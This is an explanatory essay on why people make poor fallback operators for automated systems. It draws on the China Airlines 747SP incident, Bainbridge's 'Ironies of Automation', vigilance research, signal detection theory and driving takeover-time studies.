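# Why people make poor emergency backups for automation, and how to design around it

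## Why people are kept as the fallback for automated systems

Many automated systems run without help in normal conditions but depend on a person when something goes wrong. An autopilot holds an airliner on course for hours while the pilots watch, and a control system runs a chemical plant while an operator sits at a console. A person in this position is a *fallback operator*, whose main duty is to take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits. A *takeover* is the moment when the person resumes a task that the automation was performing. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have argued for more than forty years that this arrangement gives people the hardest part of the work when they are least ready for it. The argument developed in aviation and process control (the running of refineries, power stations and similar plants), but it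 also applies to cars and software.

### A takeover at 41,000 feet

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles, nearly ten hours after leaving Taipei. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot was holding altitude and course while a linked computer moved the throttles. When turbulence changed the airspeed, the computer pulled the throttles back and then advanced them. At about 10:11 the outer engine on the right wing did not speed up with the other three, and about ninety seconds later it lost all power.

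The flight engineer noticed the engine problem on his gauges, but a second problem was developing less noticeably. With thrust missing on one side, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not use the rudder, the control best suited to the job. The wheel went to 7 degrees, then 20, and at 10:13:43 it reached the autopilot's limit of about 23 degrees. The airspeed was still falling, so that correction was no longer enough, and the aircraft began to roll slowly to the right. The crew's accounts give no sign of a warning when the autopilot reached its limit. This was a *silent failure*, one that the automation does not announce and a person must discover.

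The captain, meanwhile, was trying to understand the engine problem and the loss of speed. He disengaged the autopilot to push the nose down faster by hand. The flight recorder shows the control wheel returning to centre just after 10:14:50, which probably marks that moment. By then the aircraft had rolled 64 degrees, and disengaging the autopilot removed the only correction against the roll. The first officer told the captain they were banking. In the next 33 seconds the 747 rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet. Inside cloud, both pilots saw their attitude displays swing round and concluded the instruments had failed. The NTSB found no support for that and thought the crew had most likely become disoriented. The captain regained control only when the aircraft dropped out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. He levelled off at about 9,500 feet and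 landed in San Francisco with large pieces of the tail missing and two people seriously injured.

In a takeover, something fails, and the person must notice the failure, understand it, act and recover. Each stage can go wrong separately. Here the crew noticed one fault promptly but missed the other, and their first decisive action made the situation worse. The *takeover time*, the time from a request or failure to the person's first controlling action, was a little over two minutes if measured from the loss of the engine to the release of the autopilot. The *time budget*, the time from the request or failure to the point where harm can no longer be avoided, is harder to determine, but the aircraft was already rolling for the second of those two minutes.

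The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his flight instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The airline's manual did not class the loss of one engine during cruise as an emergency. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the imbalance growing as he had to hold the wheel further and further over. It is still uncertain how much the monitoring role was to blame, because it was after two in the morning in Taipei and the crew may have been tired.

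### Why a person is there at all

Designers keep people as the fallback for several reasons, not all of them technical. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them, but leaves them the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping operators do them. Cost is another reason, since the value of the product may not justify automating a rarely used mode of operation. The public may also refuse to accept a dangerous system with no human in it, and the law can require one, as aviation rules do when they set a minimum flight crew.

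Designers make mistakes too, and somebody has to deal with the results. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, investigators listed operator errors among its causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for operators to be removed from such systems. In the retrospective *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch, a retired member of the NTSB's staff, describes Bainbridge's paper as one of the replies to those calls. In his reading, the paper rests on the recognition that any system can fail. Automating a task therefore leaves the operator to handle whatever the designer, the manager and the regulator did not anticipate.

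For road vehicles, an international standard, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), defines the roles of the person and the system. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a driver supervises and stands ready to take over at every moment. A Level 3 system does all the driving within set conditions, without a person supervising, but it may signal a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. A Level 4 system performs the fallback itself by bringing the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state, such as a stopped car, that limits danger when the system cannot continue. This scheme is still the prevalent one, although *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that it fits poorly with what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers understand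 and need. The levels describe roles, not performance, so a driver who ignores the road while a driver-assistance feature is on still has the role of driver. Bainbridge's subject was whether people can actually fill the roles they are assigned.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* is five pages long and reports no experiment of its own. It brings together findings from process control, aviation and psychology. Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by late 2016. Its premises are claims about people at work, and each could be true or false independently of the others.

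Bainbridge begins with manual skill, which, like other learned abilities, fades without use (*skill decay*). Experienced operators move a process from one steady level to another with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. The difference lies largely in fine judgements of how much to adjust and when, and these suffer most from disuse. A once-skilled operator who has since only watched may therefore control the plant like a beginner. This adds work at a bad moment, because the operator has to make a change, wait for its effect and correct it, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from the last correction.

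Controlling a plant also takes knowledge of how it behaves, especially when the operator must find a fault or invent a response to one. Bainbridge held that people build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that they recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Without practical exercises, trainees will not understand or remember much of what they are taught in a classroom. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

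Even an expert needs to know what the process is doing today. Operators who control a plant manually keep in mind a running set of predictions and decisions about it, rather than a list of readings, and this takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Researchers now use the term *situation awareness* for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who must act immediately after a period of monitoring has little situation awareness and makes decisions with minimal information.

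Designers also can't count on the operator to notice problems early. Citing the vigilance experiments of the 1940s, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The longer people watch, the fewer rare signals they detect, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Long reliable service encourages *automation complacency*, which means checking automation less than its failure rate and the stakes call for.

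Bainbridge also argued that if a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, even though the plant may be using the computer because human judgement was not good enough to make them. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it, so that operators see the trend only when it is beyond control. The autopilot of the China Airlines 747 masked a fault in this way two years after her paper appeared.

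Bainbridge's last premise is that a plant usually needs a manual takeover because something is already wrong with it, so the operator faces unusual conditions that call for unusual actions. She argues that operators then need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but if her other premises hold, they will have less skill and a heavier workload.

Operators who deal with frequent alarms practise control and diagnosis as part of their daily work, but when the automation hardly ever needs help, they have to get that practice from training. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. If a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, she recommended that it do so automatically, in which case the operator needs no special skill to save it. Her conclusion applies most strongly to systems that somebody must stabilise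 and cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight.

She also thought the job was bad for the people who held it, calling it "very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

### Three deficits that look alike

An operator is *out of the loop* when they are not taking part in a task closely enough to know its current state or act on it promptly, though writers often use the term for everything that can go wrong with a fallback operator. Even the narrower definition covers different problems. The operator may not notice a failure, may notice it without knowing the state of the system, or may understand both but no longer have the skill to respond. These problems develop at different speeds and need different remedies.

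| What the person lacks | How the lack develops | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the failure | Within about half an hour of uneventful watching; long reliable service makes it worse | Alarms; automation that fails obviously |
| Knowledge of the current state | As soon as the person stops following the task; rebuilding it can take many minutes | Time before taking control; good displays; a part in the normal work |
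| Skill in control and diagnosis | Gradually, over months or years without practice | Regular hands-on control; simulator sessions |

A remedy for one deficit may do little for another. An operator can learn from an alarm that pressure is rising, but not what the plant has been doing for the past hour. A good simulator session last month doesn't help the operator know which pump is out of service tonight. Experimenters commonly measure *return-to-manual performance*, which is how fast and how well a person performs a task after the automation stops doing it. They can't tell from a poor score alone which deficit caused it.

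The China Airlines captain had never had an engine fail in flight, but he had handled engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training, so ignorance of the procedure does little to explain what happened. At first, he seems to have been unaware of the roll and of how hard the autopilot was working. Skill became a separate problem once the aircraft was out of control, because the airline's simulator course did not cover recovery from unusual attitudes. The NTSB found that the major US carriers' courses were similar.

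### Is human variability the problem?

Some researchers object to the view of the operator behind much of this work. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) traces that view to Paul Fitts, a founder of the field, who in 1951 compared people with machines function by function and stressed how fallible people were. Hollnagel and Dekker complain that the field has ever since treated variation in how people work as a defect to be removed by training, procedures, design or more automation. They think this variation is why systems work at all, because the work never quite matches what planners imagined and people adjust to make up the difference.

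One of their examples comes from a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of anaesthetic teams who had received a new patient monitor for heart surgery. The teams devised an elaborate routine for setting up the monitor before each operation, because without it they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen. The other example is the Boeing 737 MAX. In two fatal accidents, software that the pilots had never heard of forced the plane's nose down. No procedure fitted the situation, and the pilots lacked the knowledge to improvise one.

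The objection implies that fallback work includes the small adjustments people make all day, which rescue the system without appearing in any record of takeovers. A design that removes people from normal operation loses those rescues too. The objection also implies that training should equip operators to adapt rather than make them more uniform. But Hollnagel and Dekker argue from cases and do not measure how often adjustments help, and variation can also do harm. On the China Airlines flight, the engineer left out a step of the procedure for the failing engine, and the captain ordered a restart 11,000 feet above the maximum restart altitude.

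The complaint mostly doesn't apply to Bainbridge, who objected to how work was divided rather than to automation itself. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. She also described a paradox in which automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. But she cited simulator research in which an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit, although people did better by hand on a single, simple loop. The last part of her paper discusses computers that advise operators or share their load while they stay in control.

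The *degree of automation* is how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine performs. *Engagement* is the share of normal work in which the person decides or acts, rather than watches or approves. The argument applies when the degree of automation is high, engagement is low, and safety still depends on a person taking over. Designers can easily create this situation if they assume that a machine can replace a person in one part of a system without changing the other parts, an assumption that Hollnagel and Dekker call the substitution principle. The assumption fails here because operators also relied on the normal work to keep their skills and know the state of the plant.

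## Noticing a failure that almost never happens

A fallback operator cannot take over until they notice something is wrong. In a silent failure, they have to pick out one abnormal event from hours or years of normal operation, and its rarity makes that harder. Attention drifts during a long watch with little to see. People also look less often at equipment that has always worked, and they want stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely find.

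### Attention on a long watch

According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more of the blips on their screens the longer they watched. Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory with a clock-like device. Participants watched a display that moved in single steps and looked out for an occasional double step, according to a short history of this work by Noyes. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of a US National Research Council volume on tank crews and similar teams, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Across many later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came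 within the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour rest, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement, but urging them to pay close attention made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed and find that psychologists still disagree about what declines. One candidate is *sensitivity*, the observer's ability to tell a signal from its background. Another is the *criterion*, the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. A 1977 review concluded that the criterion nearly always becomes stricter during a watch and that sensitivity often does not change. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, however, found some loss of sensitivity in most of the 138 conditions it covered.

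Critics replied that many vigilance tasks are so easy that participants raise almost no false alarms. A stricter criterion can then reduce only correct detections, so the usual calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. People may also stop paying attention for a while. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allowed for such lapses, the lapses accounted for the apparent fall in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept much of this criticism but think it goes too far to deny that sensitivity ever falls. The dispute matters in practice because a sharper display helps an operator who can't tell a fault from noise but does little for one who is thinking about something else.

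Operators do think about other things. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites estimates that people spend 24 to 60 per cent of their time on thoughts unrelated to the task at hand. It also describes an experiment in which Casner and Schooler interrupted pilots during simulated approaches to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more when the automation was doing more and they were not interacting with it. They could have used the free time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters.

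In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to try to distinguish this kind of disengagement from tiredness. Twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes followed a rule. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. After longer waits, the volunteers responded more slowly, and in the seconds before the change their eyes had moved around the display less and rested longer in one place. As they spent more time on the task, they blinked more often and for longer, but did not respond more slowly.

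The volunteers' judgements were about 90 per cent correct, and longer waits did not clearly reduce that figure. But the researchers excluded trials with no response, roughly a tenth of the total, so the figure doesn't count changes that people missed altogether. Eye movements predicted whether the next response would be fast or slow 56 per cent of the time at best, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is far too weak for a device that warns operators when their attention has drifted.

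### Why people check reliable automation less

Operators miss failures when they are busy as well as when they are bored. In a 1993 experiment that Gouraud and colleagues describe, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave non-pilots a simulated flight with three jobs: keeping the aircraft on track, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. Participants detected more than 70 per cent of engine problems when they did all three jobs by hand. Their detection rate fell substantially when automation monitored the engines and they had to catch its failures while doing the other two jobs, but not when supervising the automation was their only job.

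This result became the standard evidence for automation complacency. The participants could spot the failures when they had nothing else to do, but with three jobs they paid less attention to the automated one. Other studies that Gouraud and colleagues cite tracked eye movements and found that operators looked less at the raw readings when automation was handling them.

Checking a reliable system less often can be reasonable. An operator with three jobs has to neglect something, and the automated job is usually the safest choice. Missed failures alone therefore don't prove complacency; a researcher would also have to work out how much checking was enough. Incident records are limited evidence too. In NASA's database of aviation incident reports, 77 per cent of the cases in which investigators suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. Because those cases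 were selected for suspected over-reliance, the figure can't show how often pilots monitor reliable automation well.

### Why rare faults call for stronger evidence

Even an observer who never tires or looks away will miss more faults when faults are rare. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains why. Suppose an inspector gives each case a score for how abnormal it looks. The scores of sound cases form a bell curve, and those of faulty cases form another of the same width, centred at a higher score. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. When d′ is 2, the curves overlap, so some sound cases score higher than some faulty ones, and the inspector has to choose a score above which to call a case faulty.

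Let x be the score measured from the midpoint between the centres. A faulty case is then e^(d′x) times as likely as a sound case to produce that score. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the inspector should report a fault whenever this ratio reaches a threshold β:

β = (share of sound cases ÷ share of faulty cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Setting e^(d′x) equal to β and solving for x gives the position of the line, c = ln(β)/d′. The inspector detects the faulty cases above c, which are a fraction Φ(d′/2 − c) of all faulty cases, where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z.

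If half the cases are faulty and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 1 and c is 0, and the inspector detects Φ(1), or 84 per cent, of the faults. If 1 case in 100 is faulty, β rises to 99 and c to about 2.3, and an inspector with the same eyesight detects about 10 per cent.

| Faulty cases | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Criterion c | Faults detected | False alarms per 10,000 cases |
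|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0 | 84% | about 790 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | about 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1.15 | 44% | about 160 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 0 | 84% | about 1,570 |

The inspector who detects 10 per cent of faults is not being careless. In 10,000 cases with 100 faults, that inspector misses about 90 and raises about 5 false alarms, for about 95 errors, whereas keeping the line at zero would produce nearly 1,600. But someone who never looked and reported nothing would make only 100 errors, so if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the inspection is hardly worth doing.

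Weighting misses more heavily moves the line back, as the lower rows of the table show, but it also produces a great many false alarms. It works only if operators believe misses are that serious. Shutting down a healthy plant has an immediate cost and someone will ask why it happened, whereas most decisions to let an odd reading pass have no consequences.

Real observers shift in the direction the theory predicts. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2 to 36 per cent. Both correct detections and false alarms rose as larger discs became more common, which is what happens when people accept weaker evidence.

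The same process, rather than fading attention, may explain part of the vigilance decrement. People often begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, then report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this account.

An observer searching a large image has the added difficulty of deciding when to stop. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, partly because they give up the search sooner. Jeremy Wolfe and other researchers have studied this *low-prevalence effect*. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) points to this risk in naval work, where operators search sonar images of the sea floor for threats and may go through an entire set without finding one.

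Smith and colleagues tested 36 trained military personnel over more than 24 hours without sleep, giving them software that marked possible targets. With the software, their accuracy held steady as they grew more tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The only session without the software took place while they were still alert, so the experiment can't show that the software kept accuracy up.

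### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In all these tasks, people only have to report what they find. A fallback operator also has to decide whether the automation is already dealing with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments on this, led by researchers at Volvo Cars, with 106 drivers. In the two experiments that produced the best-known result, 76 drivers each spent half an hour supervising a car that appeared to drive itself, following another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation.

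The lead car then swerved out of the lane, revealing either a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car about three seconds ahead. The test car did not brake or warn the driver, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object. Before the drive, the experimenters had told the drivers that the car had limits, that they were responsible for supervising it, and that objects in the lane were a reason to step in. The drivers also received reminders during the drive to watch the road.

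In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues used the recordings to find out when each driver reacted. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Of the 30 drivers given that requirement, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go.

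All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the situation. The object had come into view briefly before the lead car hid it again, so high-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before they reached it. But the low-trust drivers began to steer 1.9 seconds before the object, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before it. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said they had expected the car to act.

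This was mainly a failure of expectation, since the drivers were looking at the object and most reacted to it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake will watch an obstacle grow larger in the windscreen for longer before reacting than drivers who do the braking themselves. On this account, they are waiting for a clear sign that the car will not act, and by the time they get one there may be no room left to steer.

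The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on where people looked, because drivers rated their trust after the event, when they already knew whether they had crashed. Their earlier attention also seems to have mattered. Just before the object first came into view, about 70 per cent of those who went on to crash were looking at the road, compared with about 86 per cent of the others. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues found in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* that low attention to the road and slow responses to reminders during the half-hour drive were both associated with crashing. A driver who is sure the car will cope has less reason to watch the road or to act on what they see.

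Pipkorn and colleagues class the event as a known system limit rather than a silent failure, because the car was working as designed. The distinction made little difference to the driver, who got no warning that the car would not stop.

Telling drivers in general terms that a system has limits was evidently not enough. Teaching them to recognise particular situations where it fails may work better. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify failures they could predict from the circumstances. When such a failure was coming, the drivers changed how they watched the road and the car, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than in failures they could not foresee. The sample is small, and the training could only cover failures someone had already thought of.

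### What alarms can and cannot do

An alarm is the obvious remedy, because a machine can monitor indefinitely without getting bored. It can also turn a faint change into a loud and lasting one, which *Vigilance and Target Detection* identifies as one of the surest ways to improve human detection. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a driving-simulator study, concluded that people are generally unsuitable as monitors of a partly automated car if they must spot a malfunction by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing. It recommended a warning but acknowledged that drivers often ignore warnings.

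But an alarm must also draw a line between normal and abnormal readings, and rarity causes the same trouble for a machine as for a person. If faults occur in 1 case in 100, an alarm with d′ = 2 that is set to catch 84 per cent of them will produce about 19 false alarms for every real one. With a better sensor (d′ = 4) and the line still midway between the average normal and abnormal readings, the alarm catches 98 per cent of faults and produces just over two false alarms for each real one.

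People who receive too many false alarms stop responding promptly, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Smith and colleagues cite a simulated drone task in which operators complied less with alerts from a system that often gave false ones. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes similar conditions in the daily work of network security analysts, who sift through large numbers of automatic alerts, most of them false, for the few that matter. The analysts are still searching for rare events, which is the task the alarms were supposed to take over.

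Alarms miss silent failures because they respond only to conditions that their designers anticipated and their sensors can register. The car in the Volvo experiments could not detect the object, so it could not have warned the driver about it. A separate sensor can help, as long as it does not share the weakness of the automation's own sensor. Even when automation switches itself off, the crew may not notice. Gouraud and colleagues describe an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed in clear weather after the crew, occupied with a red light in the cockpit, failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

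Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm itself had broken. A quiet panel may mean that the plant is healthy or that the alarm has failed, and the operator can't tell which. Engineers can make an alarm test itself and send a regular signal that it is working, so that losing the signal warns the operator. This catches a cut wire or a dead power supply, but the self-test may miss a sensor stuck at a normal reading. Planted test signals can check the whole chain, including the operator.

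Automation that corrects for a fault, as the China Airlines autopilot did, can also keep an alarm from sounding. The controller corrects more strongly as the fault grows, so the reading that would trigger the alarm stays close to its target until the controller can correct no further. The reading may then drift rapidly, and much of the time available to respond may already have passed.

The operator needed to know how large the controller's corrections were. On the China Airlines flight, an alert at half of the autopilot's maximum wheel angle would have come before the aircraft began to roll. Such an alert would cause some false alarms, because turbulence and ordinary manoeuvres also call for large corrections, so designers would have to find a setting that pilots would take seriously.

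### From the laboratory to the control room

The classic vigilance tasks were simpler and duller than most monitoring jobs, and experiments with more than one source to watch have produced conflicting results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of information for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed signals throughout. In another well-known study, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal. The chapter leaves this conflict unresolved, so the half-hour figure from Mackworth's clock is a poor guide to how long a particular operator can keep watch.

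Some evidence comes from more realistic work. During three hours of simulated sentry duty, soldiers took longer and longer to detect silhouettes of enemy troops, and the researchers advised limiting such duty to an hour or less. Lack of sleep adds to the effect of time on watch. In a simulated radar task, detection fell from 100 to 70 per cent as time awake rose from 6 to 66 hours.

Laboratory experiments probably make the job look too easy, because their signals are much more frequent than real failures. Some of the classic experiments presented about 30 signals an hour, and even the rarest targets in Baddeley and Colquhoun's study appeared about once every 100 seconds. Gouraud and colleagues write of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. No experiment can reproduce that rate, and an operator may go a whole career without seeing the failure they are there to catch.

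Extensive practice is one of the more promising remedies for the vigilance decrement. Fisk and Schneider found in 1981 that the decrement disappeared once several hundred practice trials had made detection automatic. But few fallback operators will see the same failure several hundred times unless someone stages it for them.

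## Regaining control: time, awareness and how much was automated

After noticing a problem, a driver still has to understand it, choose a response and carry it out well enough to make the car safe again. Most evidence on this part of a takeover comes from driving research, because experimenters can stage the same takeover many times in a simulator and time every movement. Drivers usually respond within a few seconds, but some take far longer, and even fast responses can be poor.

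### From the first sign to stable control

Suppose a driver is reading a message on a phone when the car sounds a takeover request. The driver looks up, searches the road for the reason and realises that a lorry has stopped ahead. They choose between braking and changing lanes, put down the phone, move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedal, and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same stages. Researchers time several of them separately, such as when the driver's eyes reach the road and when their hands reach the wheel. The stages can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking around. The driver has to do all this suddenly after a period of doing little, and the thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* notes that the sudden change of task causes a spike in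 workload.

Researchers disagree about where takeover time should end. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that the international standard ends it when manual driving starts. Some studies end it when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, while others wait for the first deliberate steering or braking. A common threshold for a deliberate input is 2 degrees of steering or 10 per cent of brake travel, which *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* credits to experiments by Zeeb. The choice matters because the time people need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, so a study that stops measuring there will miss most of the extra time that a confusing situation adds.

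Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the person has regained control. It may be the wrong input, as when the China Airlines captain released the autopilot. It may also be too large or too small, so that the driver has to correct it and then adjust again.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway, with automation steering and holding the speed. In one drive the automation switched off after every six minutes of use. In another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. In both drives people needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after taking over.

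After a lag of about ten seconds, drivers steered more steadily if the automation had switched off on schedule. When it had switched off because they were looking away, their gaze remained unsettled for most of the following minute. Merat and colleagues concluded that people regain control better when they expect to. However, the study can't separate expectation from attention, because only drivers who were looking away from the road had unscheduled takeovers. These drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to drive smoothly, more than ten times the average takeover time in driving studies. They had no hazard to avoid, so this figure doesn't show how long they would need to escape a crash.

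### How quickly drivers respond

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, whereas people who heard a request with a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

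Because the experiments differed in so many ways, Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Comparison within a study | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget rather than short | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device rather than not | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 s |
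| Takeover request rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration rather than by sight alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice has better support, and it matters when interpreting the other results because many experiments put each driver through several takeovers, while a driver on the road may be facing their first.

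Drivers took longer to resume control when they had more time, so takeover time is partly a matter of choice. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton examined takeovers with no urgency in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. The 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to resume control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and those who were reading took longer. A driver who took 25 seconds may have wanted to finish the article, so the delay doesn't prove that this person would have been helpless in an emergency. Similarly, responding within a second in an urgent experiment doesn't prove that a driver understood the situation.

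Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers given more time to take over did so more slowly but better. One review concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds was adequate. In a review of 25 studies, Eriksson and Stanton found that experimenters most often allowed 3, 4, 6 or 7 seconds, with mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. Drivers given 4 seconds therefore had, on average, about 2 seconds left to brake or steer clear.

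Drivers appear to take over faster on real roads than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Many of these drivers were probably company test drivers, who would have been watching the road and expecting trouble. Liang and colleagues take the gap as a warning against applying simulator times directly to real cars, but it doesn't show that ordinary owners would take over as quickly.

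Within individual studies, drivers take over faster when they receive a takeover request. Across all the studies, however, the average takeover time is longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds). The experiments with requests tended to involve more automation, drivers who were busy with something else, and longer time budgets, all of which are associated with slower responses. The experiments without requests also had to measure response time from the start of an event, and events that experimenters can time precisely are often easy for drivers to see.

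Another weakness of mean takeover times as evidence about silent failures is that they can leave out the worst outcome. A driver who never steers or brakes, like some in the Volvo experiments, has no takeover time to include in the average.

### Why the slow responses matter most

A designer who allows enough time for the average driver will fail a large share of the others. Takeover times bunch together at the fast end and trail off into a long tail of slow responses. A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If the median time is m and the spread (standard deviation) of the logarithm is s, the share of people who have not acted within a time budget B is

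1 − Φ(ln(B/m)/s)

where Φ is the same bell-curve area as in the inspector example. Take a median of 2.5 seconds and a log-spread of 0.5. For a 5-second budget, ln(5/2.5)/0.5 is 1.39, and about 8 per cent of people act too late. For a 7-second budget the figure is 2.06, and about 2 per cent do.

These values are illustrative, but published data support similar ones. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. For a lognormal distribution, this ratio equals e^(s²/2), so s is about 0.48. Dividing their overall mean of 2.72 seconds by 1.123 gives a median of 2.4 seconds.

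Another group has a lower median than this one, at 2.2 seconds, but a log-spread of 0.7. Both groups have a mean of 2.8 seconds, so a study that reported only means would show no difference between them.

| Time budget | Too late, median 2.5 s and log-spread 0.5 | Too late, median 2.2 s and log-spread 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 8% | 12% |
| 7 s | 2% | 5% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The typical driver in the more varied group is faster, but that group has more than twice as many failures at 7 seconds and about five times as many at 10 seconds. The gap may be even wider in real conditions, because Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times tend to vary more when the mean is longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

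The table overstates safety because it counts a driver as safe if they act at any point within the time budget. If the car needs 2 seconds to brake or change lanes, a 7-second budget leaves only 5 seconds for the response, and the share who act too late rises from 2 to 8 per cent. The calculation also assumes that response times stay the same when the budget changes. People take longer to respond when they have more time, so extra seconds improve safety less than the table suggests.

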